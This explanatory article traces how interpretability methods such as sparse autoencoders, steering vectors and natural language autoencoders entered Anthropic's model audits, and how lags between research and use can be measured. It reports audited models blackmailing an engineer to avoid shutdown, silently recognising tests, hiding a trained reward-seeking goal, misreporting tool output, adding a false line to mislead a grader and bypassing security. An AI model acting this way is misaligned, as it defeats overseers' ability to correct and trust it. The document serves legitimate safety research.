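# How interpretability methods enter routine safety audits at AI developers

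## Background: safety audits, interpretability methods and what counts as adoption

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal state produces its behaviour. Its methods began in research papers, many of them about models much smaller than commercial ones. Since 2025 some AI developers have used a few of these methods on their own commercial models, in safety tests before and after release. It is hard to measure how long a method took to move from research to audits, because it rarely has one obvious starting date and "use in an audit" can mean anything from a single experiment to a fixed step in a written procedure.

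### Alignment audits

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude run on these models. The developer trains the model first on a large amount of text, then on examples and scores that turn it into an assistant. An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether the model has unwanted goals or tendencies. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) uses the term specifically for the search for hidden objectives. The company's later audits also cover misleading statements to users, help with misuse and deliberate underperformance on tests.

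Developers do most of this work themselves and publish the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model under two sets of safeguards, states that the company ran most evaluations in-house and also brought in external evaluators. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists the outside testers for version 5.2 as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body; METR, a non-profit; and Frontier Design. Some investigators are auditing agents, which are AI models that use a set of tools to investigate a target model.

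Safety auditing starts well before release. Developers save snapshots of a model during training and can examine each one. Early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or Arabic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how an interpretability method led the researchers to the cause, a batch of faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language. Developers may also test a model before their own staff get it. *Section 4a*, an outside reader's summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, mentions a 24-hour window of alignment testing before internal deployment. Developers then test the model before public release, monitor it in use and investigate any incidents.

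Most of these tests are black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning. White-box methods use the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) or its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). In the card for version 5.1, white-box analyses take up about four of the alignment chapter's 49 pages. Anthropic placed them under a heading about the assessment's reliability, which suggests that the company uses interpretability there mainly to check its behavioural tests.

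### Why behaviour alone can mislead

A model can behave well for bad reasons. Anthropic researchers wanted to study such a case where they already knew the reason, so they built a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a flaw. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about 52 invented errors in reward models, the automatic graders that score a chatbot's answers during training. One such error was favouring any recipe that contains chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, and it began to exploit others as well. This suggests that it had one general aim, to please the grader, rather than 47 separate habits. The researchers then trained it never to admit this aim. Each quirk looks harmless and doesn't reveal the aim by itself. For example, a user who asks why the model put chocolate in an omelette recipe will get an evasive answer.

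The other problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's simulations, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and learns something compromising about him. If Claude declines to blackmail him, that is reassuring only to the extent that Claude treated the situation as real. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the model's activations often showed signs of suspicion that were absent from its written reasoning. These signs appeared 16% of the time in a test of destructive actions during coding, where Claude never voiced suspicion, and on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. They appeared in less than 1% of ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share.

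These percentages come from an interpretability method, and nobody can check them directly against what the model took the situation to be. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked them indirectly by rewriting test scenarios to look more realistic. The measured rate fell, as it should if the method tracks awareness at all. For more recent models, part of the problem is visible without special tools. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 openly voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

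An audit becomes less accurate the more often the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases and never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises a quarter of the test cases, the audit will measure a rate of 7.5%, which is still a useful warning. If it recognises 95% of them, the audit will measure 0.5%, and the model will look safe.

Black-box methods can still help uncover a hidden goal. The flawed Haiku model did not reveal its goal when writing as the assistant, but when Anthropic's researchers made it write the user's side of the conversation as well, it sometimes produced questions directly about that goal. The case for a white-box method therefore depends on what it adds to simple black-box techniques like this one.

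### Six methods

As a model processes a token, each layer computes a vector of numbers, often thousands of them, called the activation and written $h$ here. A single entry means little to a reader, and the methods below are different ways to extract usable information from the whole vector.

A linear probe is a simple classifier for one property. It takes in an activation and gives out a score between 0 and 1:

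$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $w$ is a vector of weights, $b$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researcher collects activations with and without the property, say from true and false statements, and fits $w$ and $b$ to tell them apart. For a toy activation of two numbers, $h = (1.5,\ 0.5)$, with $w = (2,\ -1)$ and $b = -1$, $w \cdot h + b$ is 1.5 and the score is about 0.82. The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts such as factuality or harmfulness correspond to directions in the space of activations. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a simpler way to find such a direction, which is to take the average activation with the property and subtract the average without it. An auditor would use a probe to check one yes-or-no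 question many times, for example whether the model's state at each point in a long transcript resembles its state during known falsehoods. The auditor has to think of the question beforehand and find labelled examples for it. If the examples also differ in length or topic, the probe may detect that difference instead of the property.

With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the auditor doesn't need to know what to look for. An SAE is a network that takes in an activation and gives out a list of features, few of them active at once, each with a strength $f_i$. It rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions $d_i$ from a dictionary that it learned in training:

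$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and it keeps the list of features short by also penalising the use of many. The features come without names, so a person or another model reads the texts on which each feature is most active and writes a label for it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes this labelling as the slowest part of the method and the point where it becomes less reliable. An auditor would ask which concepts are active while the model does something odd, and whether any of them don't belong there. In the omelette case, Anthropic's researchers found that features for the biases of reward models were active during the recipe, alongside features for cooking. An SAE can also lack a feature for the concept that matters, and it is hard to know in advance where these gaps are.

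An active feature may still have no effect on what the model does. To find out, researchers use a steering vector, a direction $v$ that they add to the activation while the model runs, in order to strengthen or weaken a concept:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, \lVert h \rVert\, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength relative to the size of the activation, and a negative value weakens the concept. Steering takes a running model and a direction, and produces changed behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and which Claude Opus 4.6 completed with "rabbit". They made a vector that pointed from a plan for "rabbit" towards a plan for "mouse" and added it at the line break. At sufficient strength, "rabbit" no longer appeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. They put the success rate at only about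 half, and some of the completions were odd ("that of a mouse in a house of a cat"). An auditor would use steering to test whether a concept affects the model's behaviour. If bad behaviour rises when the auditor weakens the direction for "this is a test", the earlier good result was probably partly due to evaluation awareness, though strong steering can also disturb the model in other ways.

An attribution graph answers a narrower question: which internal features contributed to this particular output? It takes in one prompt and one output token and gives out a network of nodes and arrows. The nodes are features, and an arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ carries a weight, in the simplest form

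$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the first feature is and $w_{s \to t}$ is how strongly it feeds the second. With an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.4, the arrow has a weight of 1.2. Such graphs grew out of circuit analysis, the search for the small part of a network that produces a given behaviour. Individual neurons are poor nodes for this purpose. As Dunefsky and Chlenski, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain, one meaningful feature usually combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, so a graph of neurons becomes too large to read. With sparse features in their place, a graph for the couplet could run from the words "grab it", through a feature for the rhyme, to a feature for "rabbit" that is active before the second line begins. An auditor would turn to a graph when one specific output needs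 an explanation. Reading it takes training, and the explanation holds for that prompt only.

The last two methods give their results in ordinary language. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It takes in one or more activations together with a question in plain English, and gives out an answer in plain English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and, at an early layer, add one of the target model's activations $v_i$ at each placeholder:

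$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert\, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

This is the steering formula with $\alpha = 1$, so the oracle receives the target model's state by being steered with it. Its training set of about a million examples includes questions about hidden instructions given to the target model, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the point where the activation was taken. The researchers then tested the oracle on models that had learned to hint at a secret word, such as "tree", without ever saying it. When asked directly for the word, the oracle got it right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method.

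An auditor can ask an oracle almost any question, but a correct answer may not show that the oracle used anything in the model's state beyond the input text. Activations carry a good deal of information about the text that produced them, so an oracle could reconstruct the text and answer from that alone. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this the text-inversion confound and considers it one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. The secret-word test avoids it because the word doesn't appear in the prompt.

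A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question at all. It consists of two models. The activation verbalizer (AV) turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the activation reconstructor (AR) sees only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation from them. Training pushes both to reduce the average error of the round trip:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h)) \rVert^2$$

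The idea is that a description which lets the reconstructor recover the activation must have captured much of what was in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect copy. Their NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. A high score doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The text is readable largely because of a first round of training on summaries that Claude wrote and a penalty that discourages the verbalizer from drifting into a private code.

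Auditors use an NLA to look for anything in an activation that the model has not written down. In the blackmail test, one NLA text read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", while Claude's output contained no such remark. There is some evidence that NLA texts add information beyond the transcript. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B, a small open model, could report facts such as the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. Under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, the model did better when given NLA texts than when given the essay itself. But NLA texts also contain made-up details. The explanation for the couplet mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes, distrust single claims, and seek confirmation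 from another method.

### Stages of adoption and publication lag

It helps to separate three stages of adoption. First reported use means that one published audit includes results from the method. Repeated use means that the method appears in consecutive audits. Required use means that a written procedure calls for it. The audit must cover a model that the developer releases or puts to real use, so Anthropic's March 2025 work on the chocolate-loving Haiku model, which was practice on a model organism, doesn't count as adoption of SAEs.

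Publication lag is the date of first reported audit use minus the date of the method's first public description. The lag is negative if use came first, which can happen because developers invent some of the methods themselves. For example, the NLA paper appeared on May 7, 2026, and describes work its authors had already done in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before that model's release.

The lag between a method's appearance and its use in an audit depends on which dates are chosen. The start date could be the first appearance of the idea, the first paper on the method in its present form, or its first use on a large model. For example, Karvonen and colleagues published on activation oracles under that name in December 2025, but the underlying technique, in which a language model answers questions about activations, comes from 2024 work by Pan and others. Counting from the earlier work gives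 a longer lag, even though nothing any developer did has changed. For NLAs, it is unclear who came first, because another researcher, Chalnev, independently arrived at a very similar design at about the same time. The end date could be when the audit took place or when the developer wrote about it, which is sometimes months later. A lag is therefore hard to interpret unless both dates are given with it.

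Medicine has had the same problem for longer. Research is often said to take 17 years on average to reach clinical practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that hardly any two measured the same thing. Three separate estimates arrived at 17 years. One covered the time from original research to implementation by adding up figures from studies of different phases. Another traced papers on newborn care back through four generations of citations. In the third, 17 years was the upper limit for the time from a drug's discovery to its sale. The reviewers suspected the agreement partly reflected how far back citation indexes and people's memories reach. Averages also hid wide differences between treatments, even within newborn care, where the interval ranged from 13 years for artificial surfactant to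 21 for intravenous feeding.

The choice of lag affected the results of a study of British heart research, which put the yearly return from better health at 13% with a lag of 10 years, 9% with a lag of 17 and 6% with a lag of 25. Yet *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* observes that the 17-year figure became even more popular after the review criticized it.

Morris and colleagues also found that formal guidelines can come before or after practice. Some treatments were in use before any guideline mentioned them, and doctors widely gave the drug lidocaine to heart-attack patients for 25 years with no evidence that it worked. An interpretability method could likewise become routine in audits without any written requirement, and neither routine use nor a requirement would prove that it finds anything.

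Any set of publication lags is distorted, however carefully one picks the dates, because a method that nobody adopts has no lag. If researchers publish ten methods and developers adopt three of them, each after a year, the average lag is one year and the other seven methods are left out. Several of the medical studies had this defect because they started from successful treatments or famous papers and worked backwards. The distortion is worse for recent methods. Of those published in early 2026, only the ones that developers adopted within months can have a lag by the end of the year, so adoption will appear to be speeding up even if it is not. Listing the methods not yet adopted alongside the adopted ones, with the time since each was published, partly corrects the problem.

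The second distortion comes from unpublished use. If a developer runs probes on every snapshot but never mentions them, the published record will show a late start or no start at all. A company that writes long system cards will look like an early adopter next to one that writes short ones, whatever either does internally. A card can also feature an experiment that the developer ran once and never repeated, so a mention doesn't establish routine use. If a card doesn't mention a method, that is weak evidence that the developer doesn't use it, and how weak depends on how much the developer usually discloses.

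### Five attributes of an innovation

Dates can show how quickly a method spread but not why. A common starting point for explaining why is *Diffusion of Innovations*, in which the sociologist Everett Rogers names five attributes that affect how fast people take up something new. He means these attributes as potential users perceive them, and their perceptions may differ from what a laboratory test would show.

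Relative advantage is the improvement over whatever people already use. Auditors already use black-box testing, so for them the advantage depends on what an interpretability method finds that a cheaper test would miss, and on how much the method costs. For the company, relative advantage also includes commercial gain or loss. Compatibility is the fit with existing habits and needs. A method that needs a model's weights suits a developer's own team but is no use to an outside auditor who can only send prompts and read replies. If no audit standard recognises a method, auditors have to fit it in alongside the methods that a standard does recognise.

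Complexity is how difficult an innovation is to understand and use, and it is the only one of the five that slows adoption as it increases. It affects how usable a method is and how many trained people a company must hire. Anthropic acknowledges that trained researchers must carefully interpret the outputs of SAEs and attribution graphs, and presents the plain text of NLAs as a way to avoid this. Trialability is the chance to try something on a small scale before committing to it. Public code makes a method easier to try, as do the trained NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models. Model organisms also help, because an auditor can use them to test a tool against a known answer.

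Observability is how easily others can see a method's results. Published audits and disclosure rules increase it, but interpretability methods start with low observability, because when an audit finds no hidden goal, outsiders cannot tell whether there was none or the method missed it.

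## Anthropic's published audits, release by release

Within a year, Anthropic's system cards went from mentioning interpretability in passing to reporting several white-box methods per audit. Anthropic picked the experiments and decided which to publish, Claude models graded many of the transcripts, and outsiders without the model's weights cannot repeat the analyses. The cards are therefore better evidence of when Anthropic first reported a method than of how well it worked.

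### From pilots to repeated use

In May 2025, Anthropic described its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4 as a first pilot, without most of the interpretability tools that it expected to matter in later audits. The model's system card lists "lightweight interpretability pilots" among the reasons for not suspecting a hidden goal, but the list doesn't name the methods used. The alarming findings came from the model's behavior. In a simulation, Opus 4 threatened to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs, even when emails stated that its successor was more capable and shared its values. Anthropic reported that such attempts at self-preservation were obvious to anyone who read the transcripts, so examining the model's internals had little to add.

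Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 had headings for an automated behavioural audit, model welfare and tests of agentic misalignment, but none for interpretability.

*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a newsletter about safety research, credits the September 2025 release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with introducing audits based on interpretability. In the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic compares snapshots of the model from different points in training, a method it calls model diffing. Four SAE features became more active on tests of misalignment as training went on. Anthropic labeled them "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". All four would fit a model that increasingly treated these tests as artificial. Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, notes that the model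 as a whole became more aware of evaluations over the same period. Anthropic also exaggerated the difference between two snapshots' output probabilities. This brought out more talk of tests and a new bluntness that Anthropic attributed to its training against flattery.

In its November 2025 audit of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic used SAE features to explain how an early snapshot of the model responded to fake search results. An AI auditor had given it fake search results about Anthropic closing its interpretability team during a scandal. The model ignored them and wrote the user a summary of progress in the field from what it already knew. Anthropic examined the transcript with an SAE of about 3 million features. A feature for prompt injections (instructions or claims planted in a document to manipulate a model) was active on the fake results, followed by features for ignoring prompt injections,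 for "holding back one's true thoughts" and for fake explanations.

Anthropic concluded that the model had correctly recognised the results as planted, had learned in training to ignore such text, and represented its own silence as a form of concealment. The same pattern appeared in other training transcripts, such as when the model silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals. A black-box check also supported the conclusion. When the researchers had the model continue a document analysing the transcript, 12 of 30 continuations mentioned that the omission could count as uncooperative or deceptive.

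The same audit also found that a feature for fraud and false identities was active when the model played a human character, even in a harmless exercise. Anthropic could not tell whether the model represented the roleplay as deceptive or was only checking for deception before agreeing to play along.

The Opus 4.6 audit, published in February 2026, added attribution graphs and a tool that turns activations into text. Anthropic combined several methods to investigate a case of apparent lying. Researchers rigged a code tool to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Active SAE features for bugs and deception made the researchers suspect a deliberate lie. The attribution graph suggested instead that the model had already computed 491 while reading the question, and that this result outweighed the tool's output. But after the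 model had written 491, deception features did become active, and the activation-to-text tool produced phrases about a deceptive response. It seems that the model did not plan to mislead anyone but registered afterwards that its report was false.

The table lists the main white-box work in each audit.

| Release | White-box methods | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | Unspecified pilots | Does the model have a hidden goal? | No sign of one |
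| Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | None among the alignment headings | | |
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | SAE features, steering vectors | Does the model behave well because it recognises tests? | Partly, on some tests |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | SAE features, steering vectors | Why did it hide search results? Does recognising tests still matter? | It treated them as planted; recognition mattered less than in Sonnet 4.5 |
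| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | SAE features, steering vectors, attribution graphs, NLAs | Why does it misreport tools or switch languages? Does it recognise tests silently? | Earlier calculation outweighed the tool; early guess about the user's language; silent recognition on many tests |
| Mythos Preview (2026) | SAE features, emotion vectors, NLAs | Do training transcripts contain misconduct? | Some manipulation, bypassed security and an attempt to fool a grader |

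SAE features appear in every audit from Sonnet 4.5 on, a clear case of repeated use. NLAs have at least two reported uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write in a research paper that they plan to use NLAs to check for unspoken evaluation awareness in future pre-release audits, but this plan doesn't make the check a requirement.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness

Model diffing showed that features related to tests had become more active in Sonnet 4.5, but not whether they affected the model's behaviour, so Anthropic used steering to find out. The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features, including the four from model diffing. The other four were differences between the activations for paired prompts, such as one about an AI undergoing a test and one about an AI in an ordinary conversation.

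They then suppressed one direction at a time while the model worked through 100 scenarios where it could do something wrong, such as deleting evidence. Without steering, the model voiced suspicion of a test in over 80% of the scenarios and misbehaved in none. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it voice less suspicion. The most effective ones raised the rate of misaligned actions to 8 or 9%, while most of the others gave rates between 0 and 5%. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features of the same size and saw no misaligned actions, so interfering with the model's activations is not enough on its own to produce the effect.

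Anthropic emphasised that even the steered model misbehaved less than the older Claude Sonnet 4, whose rate on these scenarios was about 11%. But on this test, the strongest interventions undid about three quarters of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Sonnet 4. That figure is probably an overestimate, because it is based on the highest of 14 results. Steering had a smaller effect on other tests. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, it raised the number of misaligned actions from zero to one or a few, while Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of them. On scenarios about financial crimes, the number stayed at zero.

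A single case can be hard to interpret. In one scenario, the model worked for a company, had shared the company's techniques with students, and had the chance to delete the files before a compliance scan. Normally it refused, without mentioning a test. With the testing direction suppressed, it did its routine jobs and then deleted the files. This suggests that unvoiced awareness of being tested contributed to the refusal. But the steered model also deleted the files without reasoning about it in writing, which is unusual when Claude misbehaves without steering, so the intervention may simply have made it worse at thinking.

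An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to the same steering and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4 on the 100 scenarios. The final model was more robust, so later training had improved its behaviour in ways that did not depend on recognising tests. Anthropic's overall conclusion, quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, was that the model's internal recognition of tests had grown during training and influenced some of its behaviour even when it did not say it recognised a test.

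Anthropic repeated the experiment on the next two Opus models with different settings. In the steering formula, $\alpha$ was about $-0.25$ at the middle layer for Opus 4.5 and about $-0.1$ at every layer for Opus 4.6. Both were roughly the strongest interventions that left the output coherent.

The results for Opus 4.5 were weak. Anthropic saw modest increases in misaligned behaviour during automated audits, though random features also caused similar, smaller increases. On tests of deception and flattery, suppressing some of the directions made the model behave better. Of the four directions suppressed in Opus 4.6, only the one that contrasts testing with conversation had a clear effect. Suppressing it made the model cooperate more often with misuse and with harmful instructions from the company deploying it. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour rose above the normal rate of Opus 4.5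 but stayed below that of Sonnet 4.5. Its rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime stayed near zero.

The researchers also used steering to check whether the models deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous knowledge. They suppressed directions for evaluation awareness and for refusal while the models answered two sets of biology questions. If a model had been holding back because it recognised a test, its scores could have gone up, but scores did not change significantly for either Opus model.

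These experiments do not show how the model would behave with no suspicion. In the blackmail test of Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that steering almost eliminated voiced suspicion, but the text tool still detected fairly high rates of unspoken awareness. The steered results may therefore understate how much evaluation awareness improves the model's behaviour.

### Flagging training transcripts by SAE features

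A model produces far more text during training than people can read, so for Opus 4.5, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts and score the summaries for surprising or worrying behaviour. This is a black-box method. Researchers can also search the transcripts using SAE features, because a feature can be active even where the text looks harmless.

In the Opus 4.6 audit, an automated pipeline generated pairs of texts with and without a concept, and used them to find SAE features for evaluation awareness, deception and distress. Anthropic then monitored these features on a fraction of the training transcripts and had Claude filter the transcripts they flagged. Anthropic estimates that one class of features correctly detected evaluation awareness in about 1 in 1,000 transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage in which the model learns from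 scores. Many of these transcripts came from broken tasks, such as querying a database that nobody had set up or proving a false theorem. In such cases the model usually wrote that the real test might be to notice the problem, so a search of its written reasoning could have found most of these transcripts too.

Anthropic applied the technique on a larger scale to Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4b*, part of an outside reader's summary of the card, describes a pipeline that periodically sampled transcripts during training and monitored features for deception, evaluation awareness, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score through a shortcut). According to *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, the pipeline flagged a transcript if a feature's activity reached the 99th percentile. It found cases of strategic manipulation, bypassed security measures and broken rules. In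 one case, the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them, and a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active on words like "dishonest".

A threshold at the 99th percentile works well for finding transcripts to read but can't measure how common misconduct is. If the threshold comes from the same pool of transcripts, each feature flags about 1,000 out of every 100,000, whether they contain serious misconduct or none. To estimate the rate, someone would have to read the flagged transcripts and a random sample of the others. Feature names also need caution. The "guilt" feature is also active on other texts about guilt, but that doesn't establish that the model feels guilt or that guilt affected its decision.

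Anthropic used emotion vectors to investigate effects on Mythos Preview's decisions. Vectors for positive emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. An auditor who monitored only for distress would have missed this effect.

### Natural language autoencoders in the Opus 4.6 audit

The term "natural language autoencoder" (NLA) comes from the May 2026 paper. In the February card, Anthropic called its text tool an "activation oracle" and cited Karvonen and colleagues, but said that, unlike theirs, this tool was not trained to answer questions. It wrote 256 tokens of free text for each activation, and Anthropic promised to describe its training in later work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then presented the same couplet, rigged calculation and language switching as NLA results from the audit. The card's "activation oracles" were therefore NLAs, or an early version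 of them.

In the language-switching case, an early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a despairing English message from someone drinking vodka at three in the morning. The text tool's explanations mentioned Russian from the sixth word of the message, well before the word "vodka", and an SAE feature for Russia became active at the same point. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then searched for language names in the tool's explanations for five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the explanations mentioned the eventual language long before the model wrote in it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

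This early, persistent guess about the user's native language led the researchers to suspect, and later find, the faulty batch of translated prompts. This is the strongest NLA result because anyone with access to the data could confirm it without the NLA. It also shows that a system card can be incomplete, since the card's section on language switching describes the guess but does not mention the faulty data, which the paper reported three months later.

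Another case led back to a training error. On a geometry problem, Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated the correct answer of 24 and then wrote 48, with growing signs of panic. During training, the model had received a higher reward for the wrong answer. An attribution graph traced the 48 to a feature that was already active while the model read the problem. When applied to a token in the problem, the text tool produced a description of a classic geometry problem whose "standard answer is 48". Both results suggest that the model had memorised the wrong answer.

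The largest experiment measured unspoken evaluation awareness on 16 tests, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's response and generated an NLA explanation for each. A grading model then checked whether each explanation referred to a test, and a transcript counted as showing awareness if at least one did. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of the 16 tests. The model never voiced awareness on seven of those 10, and it did so in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail test.

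The choice of 5% matters because checking 50 tokens multiplies small errors. If the grader wrongly flags a fraction $q$ of explanations, and the errors are independent, the share of transcripts it wrongly marks as aware is

$$1 - (1 - q)^{50}$$

An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is enough for the grader to mark about 5% of transcripts. Two of the paper's authors graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. That agreement would not be reassuring by itself. If all the disagreements were false alarms and the false-alarm rate $q$ were 3%, the grader would mark 78% of transcripts.

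The transcripts from real use are better evidence. The method flagged only 2 of 50 conversations from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, and both were about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor. Results just above 5% are therefore hard to distinguish from noise, but the 26% on SWE-bench Verified is well above that floor.

The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, NLAs detected less of it than the model voiced, because the suspicion took up a small part of a response thousands of tokens long and the 50 random tokens usually fell elsewhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their measure is not calibrated. A figure of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and the rule of one explanation out of 50 is arbitrary. They recommend using the figures only to compare tests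 or conditions.

Anthropic used NLAs again in its audit of Mythos Preview. During training, the model was told not to use macros in a coding task. It used one anyway and added a line to the script stating that it had not. The NLA explanations described this line as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's output contained no such reasoning. A careful reader could have noticed the false line from the code alone, but the NLA supplied a likely motive for it.

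### Construct validity

A measurement has construct validity if it captures the concept it is named after. This is hard to establish for evaluation awareness because nobody can observe what a model believes. At least for Sonnet 4.5, the controls with random features rule out the simplest objection to the steering results, that any strong interference would have the same effect. A direction could still combine awareness of tests with something else.

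In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic raises the possibility that a vector mixes "this is a test" with "behave ethically", so that suppressing it would increase misbehaviour even if awareness of being tested had no influence. The company considers this unlikely, because the prompts behind its vectors do not mention good or bad behaviour and the features do not seem to be about ethics, but it can't rule it out.

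The Opus 4.6 results have another possible explanation. Harmful requests in tests often look contrived, and so do many real attempts at misuse, so a model may detect misuse by considering whether a situation is genuine. If so, suppressing that thought makes the model easier to fool, and the rise in cooperation with misuse is weak evidence of how it treats real users. Anthropic mentions this explanation alongside the more worrying one, that its tests underestimate misuse in practice. An auditor could distinguish the two by checking whether the model refuses less often in realistic cases of misuse where it shows no awareness of a test.

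The NLA measure has a different weakness. The grader counted some explanations as aware when they said only that a text matched the format of a known benchmark, such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A model can recognise the style of a question without believing that it is being tested, as a student does when practising with old exam papers. Counting these explanations may inflate the figures for capability tests, where the format is distinctive.

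The two methods have also been used to validate each other, which is circular. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used its text tool to check whether steering had reduced awareness. The later paper used steering vectors from the same audit to check whether NLAs measure awareness, and the measured rate rose and fell with the steering. The methods would agree equally well if both responded to something other than awareness, such as artificial-looking text.

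The rewritten scenarios are a more independent check because they don't involve vectors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude make the prompts of 11 tests more realistic. For example, a chemistry question with four options became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all 11 tests, though several of the differences could have been due to chance. This result isn't conclusive either, because a more realistic prompt also looks less like a benchmark.

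Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for using NLAs instead of the much simpler method of asking the model whether a transcript came from a test. First, the question invites the model to work out something it had not considered while answering, whereas an NLA processes one activation at a time and so has less opportunity to infer anything new. Second, a deceptive model could lie. Both arguments are about the design of the method, and the paper presents the first as speculation. They would be more convincing if supported by a direct comparison of the two methods on model organisms whose beliefs researchers had planted.

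### Effects on training and release

The clearest change to training followed the Sonnet 4.5 audit. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed parts of the training process that it suspected of increasing evaluation awareness, and stopped training on scenarios that resemble the traps in its tests. The company cites both the suspicion of being tested that appeared in Sonnet 4.5's outputs and the internal representations that researchers had found and suppressed. The white-box results probably strengthened the case, but the outputs alone might have been enough to prompt the changes, since they expressed suspicion in over 80% of one set of scenarios.

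The change had mixed success. An early snapshot of Opus 4.5 voiced less suspicion than Sonnet 4.5, but by the end of training its rate was similar to Sonnet 4.5's. Because steering had a weaker effect, Anthropic inferred that awareness now influenced behaviour less, though it acknowledged using different vectors and tests. Among later models, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced significantly more awareness than prior models, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also had high rates.

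Evaluation awareness also changed how Anthropic tests its models. With Opus 4.5, the company stopped using its blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios as the main evidence about this kind of risk. It said models too often recognised the scenarios as tests, which was already clear from their written responses.

Other white-box findings led to a diagnosis, as with the faulty translations and the wrong answer to the geometry problem, or to a recommendation. After the case of the hidden search results, Anthropic called for more research on how to train models against prompt injections. After the roleplay finding, it advised explaining more carefully to models when roleplay is acceptable. A developer that finds faulty data has an obvious reason to remove it, so some of these results may have had effects that Anthropic did not publish.

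The Opus 4.6 card states that none of the problems in its alignment assessment was serious enough to affect the decision to deploy. Behavioural findings have a stronger record of changing a model before release than interpretability findings. Early versions of Opus 4 readily followed harmful instructions, including requests to plan terrorist attacks. Anthropic responded with several rounds of changes and restored a training dataset it had accidentally omitted. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, advised against releasing one of these early versions after tests that did not need access to the model's internal state.

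### Publication lags

The audits give a date of first reported use for several methods.

| Method | First public description | First reported use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs for language models | 2023 | Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | About 2 years |
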